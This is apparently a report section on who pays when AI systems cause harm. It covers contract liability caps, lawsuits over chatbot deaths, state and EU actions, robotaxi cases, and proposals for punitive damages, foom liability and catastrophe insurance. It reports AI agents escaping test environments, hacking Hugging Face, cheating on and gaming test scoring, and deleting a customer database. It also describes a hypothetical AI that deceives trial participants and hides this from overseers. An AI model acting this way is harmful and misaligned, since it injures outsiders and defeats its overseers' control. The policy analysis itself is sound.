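The Hugging Face breach prompted a wider review of the industry, which found similar, though not necessarily as serious, episodes involving models from Anthropic and Meta. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped from a test environment. OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first said. They put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that let agents online, and on tasks so hard that the agents cheated.

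Anthropic's disclosures came after OpenAI's. If OpenAI's trouble made Anthropic search its own records, a developer can learn from another company's failure. This would be encouraging, because it does much less harm than waiting for each company to have its own disaster. Companies do not always learn this way, since the release in Lanzhou did not make the vaccine company in Chongqing careful.

The same news makes it very difficult to measure the effect of OpenAI's own losses. A fair test would compare developers that differed only in whether agents had damaged their systems. The Bestfoods ruling made that kind of comparison possible for polluters. But every large AI developer heard about the Hugging Face incident in the same week, and all were building more capable models at the time. If they all became more careful, damage to their own systems, a rival's embarrassment and fear of what the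 next model could do would each explain the change equally well.

The outage of 4 July is the only harm within OpenAI that came before both the publicity and the finding about Astra, so it is the best evidence of what damage to a developer's own systems does by itself. OpenAI responded with two days of repairs.

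## How much of the harm do contracts and courts now send back to AI developers?

When OpenAI's own agents knocked out an internal service in July 2026, the company had to pay for the repairs itself. When a failure hurts a customer or a stranger, the developer pays only if it fears losing business or if a contract, a court or a regulator makes it pay. As of the end of 2026, contracts make developers cover very little of what customers lose. Courts could make them cover much more, especially for deaths and injuries, but have decided very few cases about AI.

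### What customers agree to bear

Developers' standard contracts limit what the developer owes, no matter how much the customer loses. The limits in the table come from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with businesses.

| Customer | The most the developer will normally pay |
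|---|---|
| Individual using OpenAI | 12 months' payments for the service or $100, whichever is more |
| Individual using Anthropic | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more |
| Business using OpenAI | 12 months' payments |
| Business using Anthropic | 12 months' payments |

Someone who has paid $20 a month for a year could therefore recover up to $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. All four contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as the profit a business loses while its systems are down.

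The exclusions can matter more than the limits. If PocketOS, the company whose database an agent deleted, had bought the agent directly from Anthropic for $5,000 a month, the limit would be $60,000. Suppose, as before, that the outage cost PocketOS $100,000 and its customers $300,000. If $90,000 of PocketOS's loss was lost data and lost business, which Anthropic excludes, Anthropic would owe it at most $10,000. That is 2.5 per cent of the total damage, and in the earlier worked example a developer with so small a share spent nothing on care. The real PocketOS was using Cursor's agent, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic.

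Both developers promise to defend their business customers, in most cases, against claims that a model's output infringes a copyright or another intellectual property right, and to pay any damages. Neither makes the same promise for injuries, deleted data or break-ins. Developers probably accept the copyright risk because nervous customers would not buy without the promise. If so, pressure from enough customers might lead them to accept other risks too.

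In return, a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI's costs if an outsider sues over the application. Anthropic asks its business customers to cover claims about the data they supply or about use that breaks its rules. So if an outsider wins a case against a developer, the developer's business customer might have to pay.

The newest terms deal with agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what the company's personal agents, called dots, do on their behalf, including any purchases the agents make. Users must also supervise the agents, though people buy agents largely to avoid watching over the work. Anthropic likewise makes individual users responsible for the actions its models take for them. This is partly reasonable, because only the user decides which bank account to connect. But only the developer can change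 how the model behaves, and these terms weaken its reason to do so.

OpenAI's individual users and Anthropic's business customers also agree to settle most disputes in private arbitration and to give up the right to join a class action, in which many people sue together. A class action would be the obvious remedy when many people each suffer a small harm. OpenAI lets individuals opt out of arbitration within 30 days, but few people read such terms.

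These limits apply only as far as the law allows, and courts are often unwilling to enforce them when someone has died or been hurt. OpenAI's limit for businesses does not apply to gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, and large customers can negotiate better terms. Above all, a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes to someone who never agreed to it.

### What an injured stranger has to prove

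A stranger in the United States can usually sue for negligence or product liability. To win a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. In a product liability case, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Many states require a victim who blames the design to show that a safer design was practical. Other states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect.

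Negligence is hard to prove when an AI agent does something unexpected, because people have a duty to guard only against harm they could reasonably foresee. OpenAI made a similar argument after a woman sued it in Florida over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

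If an agent breaks into a website nobody told it to visit, the developer could argue that the break-in was unforeseeable. But the victim generally has to show only that this kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. After the attack on Hugging Face, a developer would struggle to convince a jury that it could not have foreseen an agent escaping from a test. Each public incident makes it easier to sue over the next one, which also gives developers a reason to keep quiet about the incidents they find.

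Victims may also struggle to use product liability law. If an agent deleted a database after completing a thousand tasks safely, the victim would have to identify what was wrong with its design, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site were not products on sale, so their victims would probably have to rely on negligence or on laws against hacking, and the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports law professor Gabriel Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, without anybody being legally responsible.

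American courts also generally refuse to make a careless company pay strangers for purely financial losses. So the car-rental firms that could not operate without PocketOS's software would have a weak case against Anthropic, even if they could prove it had been careless.

Employers must pay for many wrongs their employees commit at work, so courts might treat an AI agent like an employee. But that rule normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and the law does not treat software as a person capable of wrongdoing. Kolt (2025) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work on software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret.

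In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that whoever deploys an agent should be responsible for it. He cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and lost. Schneier's rule would give victims somebody to sue, but the deployer would pay rather than the developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that serious gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

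### The families' suits

People who sue over chatbots first have to overcome the company's claim that it is immune from being sued. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes cases as a fight over this immunity, followed by an ordinary argument about whether the product was defective. The immunity comes mainly from Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. This protection fits chatbots poorly because they write their own replies. Companies also argue that a chatbot's words are free speech.

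An early ruling went against the industry. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

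In February 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The California Superior Court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the suit by the bank acting for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her. The suit is an important test because Adams was a third party.

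OpenAI denies that it was careless and that ChatGPT caused the deaths. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. A jury could take this as evidence that the safeguards were working, but it could also ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation after detecting the danger so often.

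According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three new suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

Families of people who died may still have a better chance in court than users who suffered in other ways. In a case about addictive design, a federal court held that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. Allan Brooks says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, and that he lost money and his reputation as a result. Under that rule, someone like him would have much more trouble suing over a defective product than the parents of a child who died.

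### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that ChatGPT coaches people to harm themselves and others and gives dangerous medical advice. They also complain about the agents that hacked other companies, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

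The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids companies from misleading the public about their products. This avoids some of the problems the families face, because a state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death and can focus on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT's safety. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states want penalties against OpenAI and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

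New Mexico used the same kind of law against Meta. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and a judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. In August 2026 Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle nearly every state's claims that its products harmed children. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the New Mexico total of $942 million equaled roughly two days' revenue, and the larger settlement up to about a month's.

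One weakness of this approach is that it punishes a company for what it said about its product, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less instead of making ChatGPT safer. The suits also concern consumers, so they may do little for an organisation whose website an agent has attacked.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for young people. It introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a year after the Raines sued and before these eight states did. Lawsuits may well have prompted it, but so might bad publicity or Meta's settlement the same month. Even if the suits did make OpenAI act, Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections did not work as intended, and critics still don't consider the product safe for children.

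### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from software, including AI, that goes on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, so a developer must pay for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property caused by a defect in its software, even if the developer was not negligent.

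The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. A company cannot escape this liability by contract, so a $100 limit would not protect it from an injured user.

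But only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover data that people use for their work. A European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to recover the cost of its deleted database, and neither could its customers. A company can also defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market or into service. If a developer's internal test agent broke into an agency's site, the agency's claim would fail both because the agency is not an individual and because the developer could use this defense.

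A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people who had to prove that somebody was at fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and other victims not covered by the product rules must therefore rely on national law.

National courts can still hold developers liable. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries that its AI writes above search results. Google had argued that users could check the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for such checks in their contracts, but a person defamed by a summary has not agreed to any contract. Google also cannot share the blame with a deployer, because it both built the system and runs it.

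If other courts follow, the cost could be large. Schneier estimates that Google's summaries could contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces a summary. Most of the errors would do no harm, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

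Regulators can also fine developers. Bloomberg reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined €600 million. Victims would get none of the money, but a fine can be as effective as damages at encouraging care. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover some of the worst incidents of 2026.

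### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This is close to Robin Hanson's view that liability will restrain AI companies as it does other companies. But if Weil is right about the gaps in the law, developers can sometimes ignore the threat of lawsuits on which the administration is relying.

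Two proposals in Congress would fill part of the gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is a form of negligence liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which is strict liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face both criminal and civil liability.

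The attack on Hugging Face shows how the two approaches differ. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure what its models could do. Under the senators' approach, a court would have to decide whether that was reasonable, and OpenAI could argue that it couldn't measure the danger with the safeguards in place. Under Trahan's approach, Hugging Face would not have to prove that removing them was unreasonable. OpenAI would therefore have to weigh the possible harm to outsiders before every such test, including those that any court would consider reasonable.

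Either bill would matter most for harm to strangers, since a developer may recover the cost of deployers' losses by charging them higher fees. Neither bill could make a developer pay more than it has, so the largest disasters pose a separate problem.

Developers have resisted some attempts to make them more liable. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue the developers of the largest models over catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI to serve a client, as long as the developers publish enough about how it works. Professionals would then have to pay for more of the harm, even though they can't fix the model themselves and can only check its answers.

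### Waymo, Tesla and Cruise

Driverless cars have a longer record of injuries, lawsuits and penalties than chatbots do, and their makers differ in how directly a crash affects them. Waymo owns and runs its fleet, so after a crash it has no driver to blame and may lose the car, its passengers' trust and its permission to operate. Tesla mainly sells cars to drivers and tells them to supervise the software, much as OpenAI tells people to supervise their agents.

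A Florida jury rejected part of that division of responsibility in August 2025. The case concerned a 2019 crash in which George McGee, driving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed one third party, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured another, her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

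The jury valued the harm at $129 million and found Tesla one-third responsible, which made its share about $43 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla, which said it would appeal, therefore faced paying about $243 million, almost twice the value of the harm. But how much a developer can expect to pay also depends on how often victims win. If one in ten similar crashes led to such a verdict, Tesla could expect to pay about 19 per cent of the total harm, or about 3 per cent without the punitive damages.

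The verdict came six years after the crash, too late to affect the early versions of Autopilot. Tesla had already strengthened the system's warnings on about two million cars in December 2023, after a federal investigation. When it launched its own taxi service in Texas in June 2025, it put an employee in each car to watch the software. Tesla may have taken more care because it was now the operator, but a car with nobody in the driving seat also needs more supervision than one with its owner at the wheel.

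In 2024 Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. This does not prove that owning the fleet made Waymo careful, because Waymo also uses different sensors from Tesla and began on a limited set of roads that it had mapped in detail.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, also ran its own fleet, and it is the best reason to doubt that being close to failures makes developers more careful. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying in part that the company had misrepresented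 the safety of its cars.

Cruise's legal bill was small compared with the damage from losing its permits. It reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, and its main fines came to about $2 million. After losing the permits, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the business. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

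Cruise had as much reason as Waymo to fear a crash, but it still misled regulators about one. Suspending its permit took its driverless cars off the road within weeks, while the lawsuit against Tesla took years. American developers do not need a similar permit to release a chatbot or an agent, so states have no permit to suspend.

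## Can liability or insurance work for harms too large to pay for?

Cruise's owner was rich enough to compensate the pedestrian a Cruise car dragged, and California regulators could suspend Cruise's permits. But an AI catastrophe could bankrupt the developer that caused it, or leave no court where anyone could sue. The threat of ordinary damages does little to prevent such a disaster, because a developer can lose no more than its assets, however much greater the harm is.

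Insurance raises the limit on what a company can pay but doesn't remove it. In the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil, a law professor, estimates that the largest policies cover about $10 billion. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so such a policy would pay for about 1,000 deaths.

Several writers have therefore proposed charging developers before a catastrophe happens, or making somebody else pay after it.

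| Proposal | Who pays | When | Whose behaviour should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer or its insurer | After a smaller failure that could have been far worse | The developer's |
| "Foom liability" | The developer or its insurer | After a smaller failure with certain warning signs | The developer's |
| Shared residual liability | The other leading developers | After a disaster that one developer cannot pay for | The rivals', who would watch one another |
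| Government indemnity | The developer pays a fee, and the government covers the disaster | At each large training run | The developer's, when it plans a model |

### Damages for a disaster that nearly happened

*Punitive damages* are money a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes them for cases where an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, but in a way that suggests a far larger disaster was possible.

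Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but nobody could collect $10 trillion from the developer. If one such release in ten leads to a smaller injury that the developer can pay for, a court could charge it $1 billion on top of the damages for that injury. The developer would then expect to pay an extra $100 million per release, the same amount it would expect to pay if it could cover the catastrophe.

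Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that using the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

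This charges the developer for the expected harm, which is enough only if every such release ends in a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer can expect to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to restore the full incentive.

The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* can make this correction. It sets the punitive damages for one victim at

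N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for, CP is the harm this victim suffered, and CT is the total payable harm the developer should have expected to cause. In the $10 trillion example, N is $100 million. Suppose the smaller injury, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening, costs $10 million. CP is then $10 million and CT is $1 million. CP is ten times CT, so the award is ten times N, or $1 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system actually did. CT would then be $10 million and the award only $100 million, a tenth of what the incentive requires.

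The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is high if precautions against this victim's injury would also make a catastrophe much less likely, and EA is the average for all the payable injuries. An agent that deceives its supervisors would therefore lead to higher damages than one that makes an arithmetic error, even if both cost their users the same amount.

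### Suppressed failures, missing warnings and uncertain juries

A developer might work hard to prevent the small failures that lead to lawsuits but do nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Weil's formula removes much of this incentive if courts account for the chance of a lawsuit when they set the award. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of the smaller injury from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20 without making a catastrophe any less likely. The award doubles to $2 billion, so the developer still expects to pay $100 million. If the award stayed at $1 billion, the developer would expect to pay only $50 million.

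The correction works only if the developer can pay the larger award. A developer with $1 billion would lose no more than that in the rarer case, so suppressing small failures would still halve its bill. The developer would pay nothing if it eliminated all small failures or kept them secret. Large punitive damages also make secrecy more attractive, much as a heavy penalty can discourage a laboratory from reporting an accident.

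Some catastrophes may give no warning, because a system capable of enormous harm might also be able to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Weil accepts that the plan would work badly if developers were confident that near misses were rare. But he thinks a dangerous system might well reveal itself early, for example because it pursues only one task, regardless of whether it gets caught. He adds that the prospect of a lawsuit can restrain a developer even if no one ever sues.

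However, that prospect has to be a serious one. If only one release in 1,000 led to a near miss, the award in the $10 trillion example would have to be $100 billion. Most developers would again face a liability they couldn't pay.

Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that never happened. Weil told AXRP that they need only be roughly right on average, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay. This is a good reply for a very rich developer, but a weaker one when awards can exceed what the developer owns, because even unbiased mistakes then reduce the incentive to be careful. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $500 million or $1.5 billion. The average award is $1 billion, but a developer with only $1 billion would pay either $500 million or $1 billion, an average of $750 million.

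Weil argues that a jury at least knows how the system failed, while a regulator has to judge the risk beforehand. Knowing this helps the jury less than it might, because his formula uses the risk a reasonable developer would have seen at the time. He suggests that experts test the model to estimate whether it could cause a particular disaster and, if so, how likely it would be to do so.

American law is a more immediate obstacle. Courts require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are reluctant to make those damages many times larger than the compensation. In the clinical trial, the ratio would be 200 to 1. Weil doubts that courts will change these rules and hopes legislatures will.

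He would also have legislatures impose strict liability and require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. The insurance requirement would help with overconfidence. A developer that was sure its model was safe might ignore a distant lawsuit, but it couldn't release the model without persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money.

### Hanson's checklist

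Robin Hanson, who expects ordinary liability to restrain most AI companies, has proposed a special rule for one extreme case. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson argues that there are probably many near misses for every such disaster, so making developers pay heavily for near misses would also help prevent the worst case. He would use strict liability, require insurance and set the damages at

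D = (M + H) × F^k

H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers would choose. The exponent k is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deliberately deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, or stole from others. The eighth is negligent monitoring by its owners.

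Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3 and the victims lose $9 million. With no warning signs, the developer owes $10 million. With three, it owes $270 million, and with five, $2.43 billion.

The signs would be hard to count. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a wide range of abilities and took credentials and private code, so a court could easily find three signs. It might also count negligent monitoring as a fourth and deliberate deception as a fifth, since many of the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system. Finding five signs instead of three would multiply the damages by nine.

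Weil told AXRP that Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that many of the signs in the formula are matters of degree and that Hanson gives them equal weight without a good reason. Nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to use the formula, which is an advantage when experts disagree so much about that chance, but the damages might therefore bear little relation to the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks an AI catastrophe very likely, said that if countries enforced the rule worldwide, "I could see it actually helping".

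### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes making the other leading developers pay whatever damages the responsible one can't. The proposal is based on American state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. In the simplest version, the responsible developer would have to use up everything it had before its rivals paid anything.

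Suppose five developers can each pay $20 billion and one of them causes $100 billion of harm. Under the scheme, the victims would receive $100 billion instead of $20 billion. The developer responsible would lose $20 billion either way, so its own reason to be careful would not change. Any improvement would have to come from the other four, which would each have $20 billion at stake in how that developer behaved. Friedman expects them to share safety tools, agree to outside audits and put pressure on careless rivals. Lawmakers could exempt this cooperation from antitrust law.

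Rivals can pressure a developer only if they know what it is doing. Before the attack on Hugging Face, warnings about OpenAI's agents had not reached the right people even inside the company. The scheme would therefore need some form of inspection, but developers have obvious commercial reasons to keep out inspectors chosen by their rivals.

Friedman would divide the bill according to how risky each developer is, which officials could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These measures are easy to check but are weak evidence of how careful a developer is, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before.

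Pooling also does little for the largest harms. The five developers' combined $100 billion would cover 1 per cent of a $10 trillion disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### A fee for each training run

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging developers before any harm occurs. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government a risk-based fee, and the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. If a model's expected harm from such disasters were $100 million, the fee would be $100 million.

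Setting the fee requires honest estimates from people who understand the technology, many of whom work for the developers. Trout would survey a wide range of experts and pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer it. Experts earn more for answers that prove more common than the group predicted. In theory, they earn most by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to be honest too. A developer would still save money by understating its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when calculating its fee.

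The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula that favours projects with many backers. Four developers giving $1 million each would attract far more public money than one giving $4 million.

Trout argues that a known fee gives a developer clearer guidance than the threat of punitive damages, which the developer might respond to by hiring better lawyers. The plan also works for disasters that give no warning, as long as the experts can imagine them. But the experts would have to estimate the chance of unprecedented events, just as Weil's juries would. Trout recommends that the fee depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for efficiency. Unless the fee also reflected precautions, a developer could reduce it only by training a smaller model.

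A government could not compensate anyone after human extinction either, so for that risk the fee would work as a tax on danger rather than as insurance.

### When insurers reduce risk and when they only spread it

Insurance can make a developer less careful, because the insurer will pay for its failures. Economists call this *moral hazard*. An insurer reduces risk overall only if it encourages care more than the insurance discourages it.

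Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $2 billion of damage, and an insurer covers all of it for $20 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer nothing if the premium is fixed, but if the premium follows the risk, it would save $10 million a year, the same amount by which the expected damage falls. Insurers can also make the developer bear part of each loss, inspect its work, or refuse coverage until it adopts a particular safeguard.

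In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect insurers to struggle to reduce the risks of AI, as they have with hacking. Insurers mostly judge a company's computer security by questionnaires that miss important technical details, and they set most premiums by its revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may not pay less. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers provide sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, in case the record is used in court. That may reduce the company's liability, but it makes it harder to learn how to prevent the next attack.

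Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, takes a more favourable view in the study of insurance for leading AI developers. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' losses came to only 32 per cent of their premiums that year. This shows that the insurers charged enough overall and excluded enough of the worst risks, but not that they charged careful customers less or made anyone safer.

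Trout finds that insurers prevent losses best when they specialise in one industry, and especially when they are *mutuals*, which their customers own. Members of a mutual pay for one another's failures, so they have a reason to share what they know and monitor one another. A fund that taxes everyone at the same rate gives nobody a reason to be careful. Trout's example is America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed charge on each barrel of oil.

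### The nuclear industry's bargain

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to buy insurance but limited their liability, and the government covered losses above what the insurers would pay. The insurers formed a pool called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and charges more for those it rates as riskier. According to Trout, its ratings tend to agree with the findings of the government's safety regulator.

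The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

For its own cover, the government charged each operator a fixed rate multiplied by the power station's maximum output. As Trout points out, this fee could encourage care only in choosing how large a station to build. An operator that trained its staff better would have paid the government the same fee, while private insurers could have charged it less. But nobody can tell how much safety the private premiums added, because strict regulation was also making the same power stations safer.

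Weil rejects the Act as a model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the worst losses. He thinks regulators know how to make a nuclear power station safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for extremely capable AI. Trout would accept a limit on liability if it were high enough, arguing that larger damages produce little extra care beyond a certain point. The size of the limit matters, since in the earlier worked example a $100 billion failure was a hundred times as likely when the developer could lose only $1 billion as when it had to pay in full.

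Trout's plan for AI would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. A developer could not buy this cover from an insurer it owned, since it would still bear the risk itself. Trout hopes the developers would form a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly. If they did not, the government could force insurers to create a pool like the nuclear one.

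The plan would be expensive. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the insured amount. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million.

Trout thinks no company could insure itself for more than about $20 billion, which would cover 0.2 per cent of a $10 trillion disaster. For anything larger, the plan works only if precautions against a $2 billion disaster also prevent much worse ones.

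### What insurers exclude

Insurers were withdrawing coverage for some AI risks by late 2025. Until then, according to Trout, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI failures seen so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. But few policies mentioned AI, so an insurer could argue that it had never agreed to cover these failures. Large insurers and reinsurers such as Swiss Re and Munich Re warned of "silent AI", meaning AI risks that older policies might cover by accident.

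As losses grew, more insurers wrote exclusions. In November 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurance policies, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Business policies usually last a year, so new exclusions could reach many customers at renewal in 2026.

An insurance exclusion can make a developer more careful, because the developer then has to pay for the failure itself. But this works only up to the value of what the developer owns, and victims get nothing if the developer has no money. The exclusion also removes an insurer that might have inspected the developer's work.

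Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before the new exclusions. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for any one claim.

Insurers can't exclude or price a danger they haven't thought of. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in standard business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout therefore proposes that AI insurers search systematically for new threats.

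### Regulation and Ball's case against lawsuits

*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats harm that a developer cannot pay for as an obvious reason to add regulation. A regulator can require a precaution, such as a system that shuts down runaway agents, no matter how little money the developer has. Rules can also apply before anyone is hurt, while a lawsuit may take years or even decades.

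Weil replies that a regulator has to know what would make a model safe as well as how dangerous it is. Developers know more about their models, and strict liability would give them a reason to look for precautions that no rule yet requires. This is persuasive for a developer that expects to pay damages, but a judgment-proof developer has little reason to look for new precautions. Weil sees room for both approaches. A regulator could decide how much insurance a model needs, and the developer could release it if an insurer agreed to provide that much.

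Regulation can be weak too. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, caps the penalty at $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. That is 0.1 per cent of $1 billion in damage. Schwarcz and Wolff still support the law because it requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, and these reports would help insurers and regulators learn which safeguards work.

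The policy researcher Dean Ball opposes relying on lawsuits to govern advanced AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that American courts award very different sums for similar injuries, so a developer can't tell what a given risk will cost it. Most cases are settled or dismissed, which leaves few rulings to guide anyone else. In the 1980s, liability became so uncertain that vaccine and aircraft makers, day-care centres and town governments struggled to afford insurance or could not get it.

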